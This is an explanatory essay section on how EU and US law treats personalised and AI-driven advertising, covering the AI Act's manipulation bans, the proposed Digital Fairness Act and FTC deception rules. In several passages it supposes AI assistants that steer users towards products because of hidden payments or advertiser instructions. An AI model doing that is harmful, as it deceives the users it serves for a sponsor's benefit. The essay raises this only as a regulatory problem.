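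Advertising in AI assistants will make ad archives harder to design. An ad may have thousands of versions if its text changes with the conversation, and a chat with a sponsored agent is different every time. An archive could instead store the instructions the advertiser gave the agent, which might be more revealing than any single conversation.

### Average and vulnerable consumers in European law

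Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a sales practice is unfair if it falls short of professional standards and is likely to make people buy something they otherwise wouldn't. The directive covers any trader selling to consumers in the EU, online or in a shop. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, describes it as a general safety net, but one that legislators designed before personalisation and the data economy.

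The directive is strictest about hidden payment. It bans paid articles that don't make the payment clear, and since 2022 it has banned search results that conceal payments for a higher ranking. It is unclear whether an AI assistant's answer counts as a search result. But the directive also forbids traders from hiding the commercial purpose of what they do, so an assistant's undisclosed sponsored recommendation would probably already be illegal.

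The directive is harder to apply to hidden targeting. A court normally considers how a practice would affect the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". If the trader aims the practice at a group, the court considers the average member of that group. The directive also gives special protection to people who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity".

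The man who can't pay his rent four days before payday may have none of these characteristics. He might rely on another part of the directive, under which exploiting a misfortune grave enough to impair someone's judgement counts as aggressive selling. But the lender has to know about the misfortune, and it could answer that it asked only for people likely to borrow. The delivery system predicted who those people were, and it has no variable for misfortune.

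Calo argued in 2014 that vulnerability depends on the situation, and some European critics now say the same. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) of the campaign group European Digital Rights names financial pressure, exhaustion, emotional distress and loneliness as conditions that change how people respond to selling.

### Limits on data and on AI systems

The Digital Services Act bans platforms from targeting ads by profiling people with sensitive data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) explain that the ban applies even where data protection law would otherwise let the platform process the data, so a user's consent doesn't lift it.

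The act also bans ads based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. A document leaked in 2017 led people to fear that Facebook had used teenagers' moods to choose their ads. That would now be illegal in the EU, whether or not the ads worked.

These bans depend on how sensitive the data is, which isn't the same as the risk of manipulation. That makes sense for protecting privacy, but it means the bans can block a useful ad and allow a ruinous one. The mattress ad might break the rules if the platform chose it from searches that reveal back trouble, even though the woman may well need a mattress. The loan ad relies on signs of financial trouble, and financial data isn't on the list.

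The EU's AI Act addresses the philosophers' concerns more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, where this is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply whether distorting behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect, so a company can break them without intending to.

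The AI Act still allows ordinary advertising. Its preamble states that common and legitimate commercial practices, including in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the act's bans accept that using AI to personalise ads isn't inherently manipulative. But their examples of banned exploitation include advertising predatory financial products to people in poor areas who are in desperate financial trouble. The guidelines aren't legally binding, as BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers, websites and police* notes, but they suggest that the lender who advertises before payday faces more legal risk under the AI Act than under the rules on sensitive data.

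Under the guidelines, temporary circumstances such as unemployment or heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone may experience it, and tiredness presumably doesn't either, for the same reason. Exploiting loneliness could still fall under the first ban. Both bans require significant harm, so an ad that leads someone to buy an unnecessary mattress at half past one in the morning is very unlikely to fall under either.

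Lawmakers have partly accepted that AI-driven personalised advertising differs from earlier advertising, since they give special treatment to profiling and to AI. But they reserve the strongest bans for serious harm. Susser and colleagues would find these bans too narrow, because they hold that manipulation damages autonomy even when the person ends up better off.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposed Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would turn the 2005 directive into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add new rules on digital selling. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the proposal isn't yet law, since the European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions. The act would apply twelve months after entering into force.

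The proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It also lists ten "dark patterns" that would always be illegal, such as fake notifications. These rules would apply to every trader with an online interface, whether or not it personalises anything. The Commission could fine some offenders up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

It would also change who counts as vulnerable. The new test adds people in "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", wording borrowed from the existing rules on aggressive selling. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances and not only from belonging to a category. The man who can't pay his rent would have a better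 case than he has now, though being tired probably isn't grave enough to qualify.

The proposal adds little on personalised advertising itself. It would extend the limits on sensitive data and minors from platforms to other traders. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a broader ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but that ban is missing from the article on advertising, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Defenders of the difference view would most have wanted this provision. Some such ads might still be illegal under the general rules, but a regulator would have to prove it case by case. Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance* ("A missed opportunity"), complains that the proposal leaves consumers unprotected from online tracking and the trade in their data.

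Domínguez de Olazábal mainly objects that the proposal leaves too much work to users. Companies would mostly have to provide an off switch for features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing tiresome and people then blamed the law. Her example concerns addictive design, but the study of "See less" gives a further reason to doubt that user controls work for advertising, because a person can find the switch, use it and notice little difference.

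### American law and the Youth AI Privacy Act

The United States has no general federal law on personalised advertising. The FTC relies mainly on a much older ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The agency considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. An ad that hides that it is an ad can therefore be deceptive even if all its claims about the product are true. In 2016 the FTC acted against the department store Lord & Taylor for paying for a magazine article and Instagram posts without making sure readers knew it had paid for them.

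The same reasoning would apply to an assistant that hid a payment for recommending a mattress. FTC staff wrote in 2023 that people should know if an AI product's answer steers them towards something because of a commercial relationship.

When a seller aims an ad at a particular audience, the FTC decides whether it is deceptive by considering how a reasonable member of that audience would understand it. This rule dates from 1983, when sellers picked their audiences and investigators could see whom they had picked. With automated delivery, the FTC would need the platform's records to find out who the audience was.

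An accurate ad that reaches someone at a weak moment isn't obviously deceptive, so the FTC would have to show that it was unfair. An unfair practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. Hidden targeting makes injury hard to avoid, because people can hardly guard against a weakness they don't know a system has found. The loan at 1,500% a year might meet all three conditions, but most of the other ads in this debate would fail the requirement of substantial injury.

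Congress has concentrated on children. Ji and colleagues report that Senator Edward Markey questioned seven large AI companies about advertising in 2026 and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors. OpenAI limited its American ads to adults when it began testing them, so for ChatGPT the bill would make the company's existing policy a legal requirement.

Some of the bill's critics want stricter limits on tracking. In *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Daly (2026) argues that special privacy rules for children would make companies collect more data. A company can't treat 15-year-olds differently without some idea of which users are 15. The European proposal avoids this by stating that traders needn't process extra data to find out who is a minor, but its rule on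 minors therefore doesn't protect a child whose age the trader doesn't know.

The Senate Commerce Committee was due to consider the bill alongside three others in August 2026. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee then advanced four child-safety proposals, probably including this one. Congress would still have to reconcile them with a package that the House had already passed and that several senators called "toothless".

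### Which remedies follow from which view

Someone who thinks personalisation makes manipulation worse has good reason to limit profiling. EFF's *Getting Digital Fairness Right* (2026) proposes that browsers and phones should send an automatic signal refusing tracking, which companies would have to respect, and that nobody should have to pay for privacy. The signal would spare people the repeated choices that Domínguez de Olazábal objects to. It would protect them less when they use AI assistants, since a man who types that he is $212 short has revealed his weak point without any tracking. A ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, which the Commission left out, would apply to both cases, though regulators would find it harder to enforce than a limit on data.

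On the parity view, such a ban should cover generic ads too. If it is wrong to frighten someone into a ruinous loan, the same rule should apply to ads on television, billboards and phones. The 2005 directive and the proposed ban on manipulative interfaces mostly work this way. Lawmakers can also regulate the product. Britain has capped the interest and total cost of payday loans since 2015, which protects borrowers however they found the lender, or the lender found them. This avoids disputes about what information the ad delivery system had. Regulating the product works less well for mattresses, which are a good purchase for some people and a bad one for others.

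The sceptics' evidence that ads change few decisions is a reason to pass little new law, especially as new rules cost money to follow and may make free services worse. Companies have tended to use a different argument. According to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing law already addresses these harms. A company can hold both positions, but it would need evidence about how often people are harmed to support the first and evidence about whether they have a remedy to support the second.

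The Commission estimates that its proposal could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year. That figure covers all the proposal's measures and includes the value of wasted time, so it isn't evidence that targeted ads do much damage. The weak effect of the average ad is also not an argument against rules for rare but serious cases, and the AI Act's bans are roughly rules of this kind.

If the harm is collective, as Benn and Lazar argue, asking for consent and explaining each ad better will not help much, because no single user can see or change what a platform does to a population. Remedies would have to limit the platform's power, for example by letting outsiders test the delivery system or giving users a say in how it ranks ads. The Digital Services Act is a first step. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. But the platforms do these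 assessments themselves, and the Commission's study found that it is still unclear how well their measures work.

For AI assistants, the most direct remedy is to separate advice from sales, as CIPPIC proposes, so that payments can't affect the answer. There is a precedent in financial regulation. At the end of 2012, Britain banned commission on most retail investment advice, so advisers had to charge their clients instead of earning money from the products they recommended. Regulators later worried that people with small savings were going without advice because they couldn't or wouldn't pay for it. A ban on sponsored recommendations needn't have the same result, because a company could still earn money from labelled ads beside the answers, as long as the system that writes the answers has no information about who has paid.
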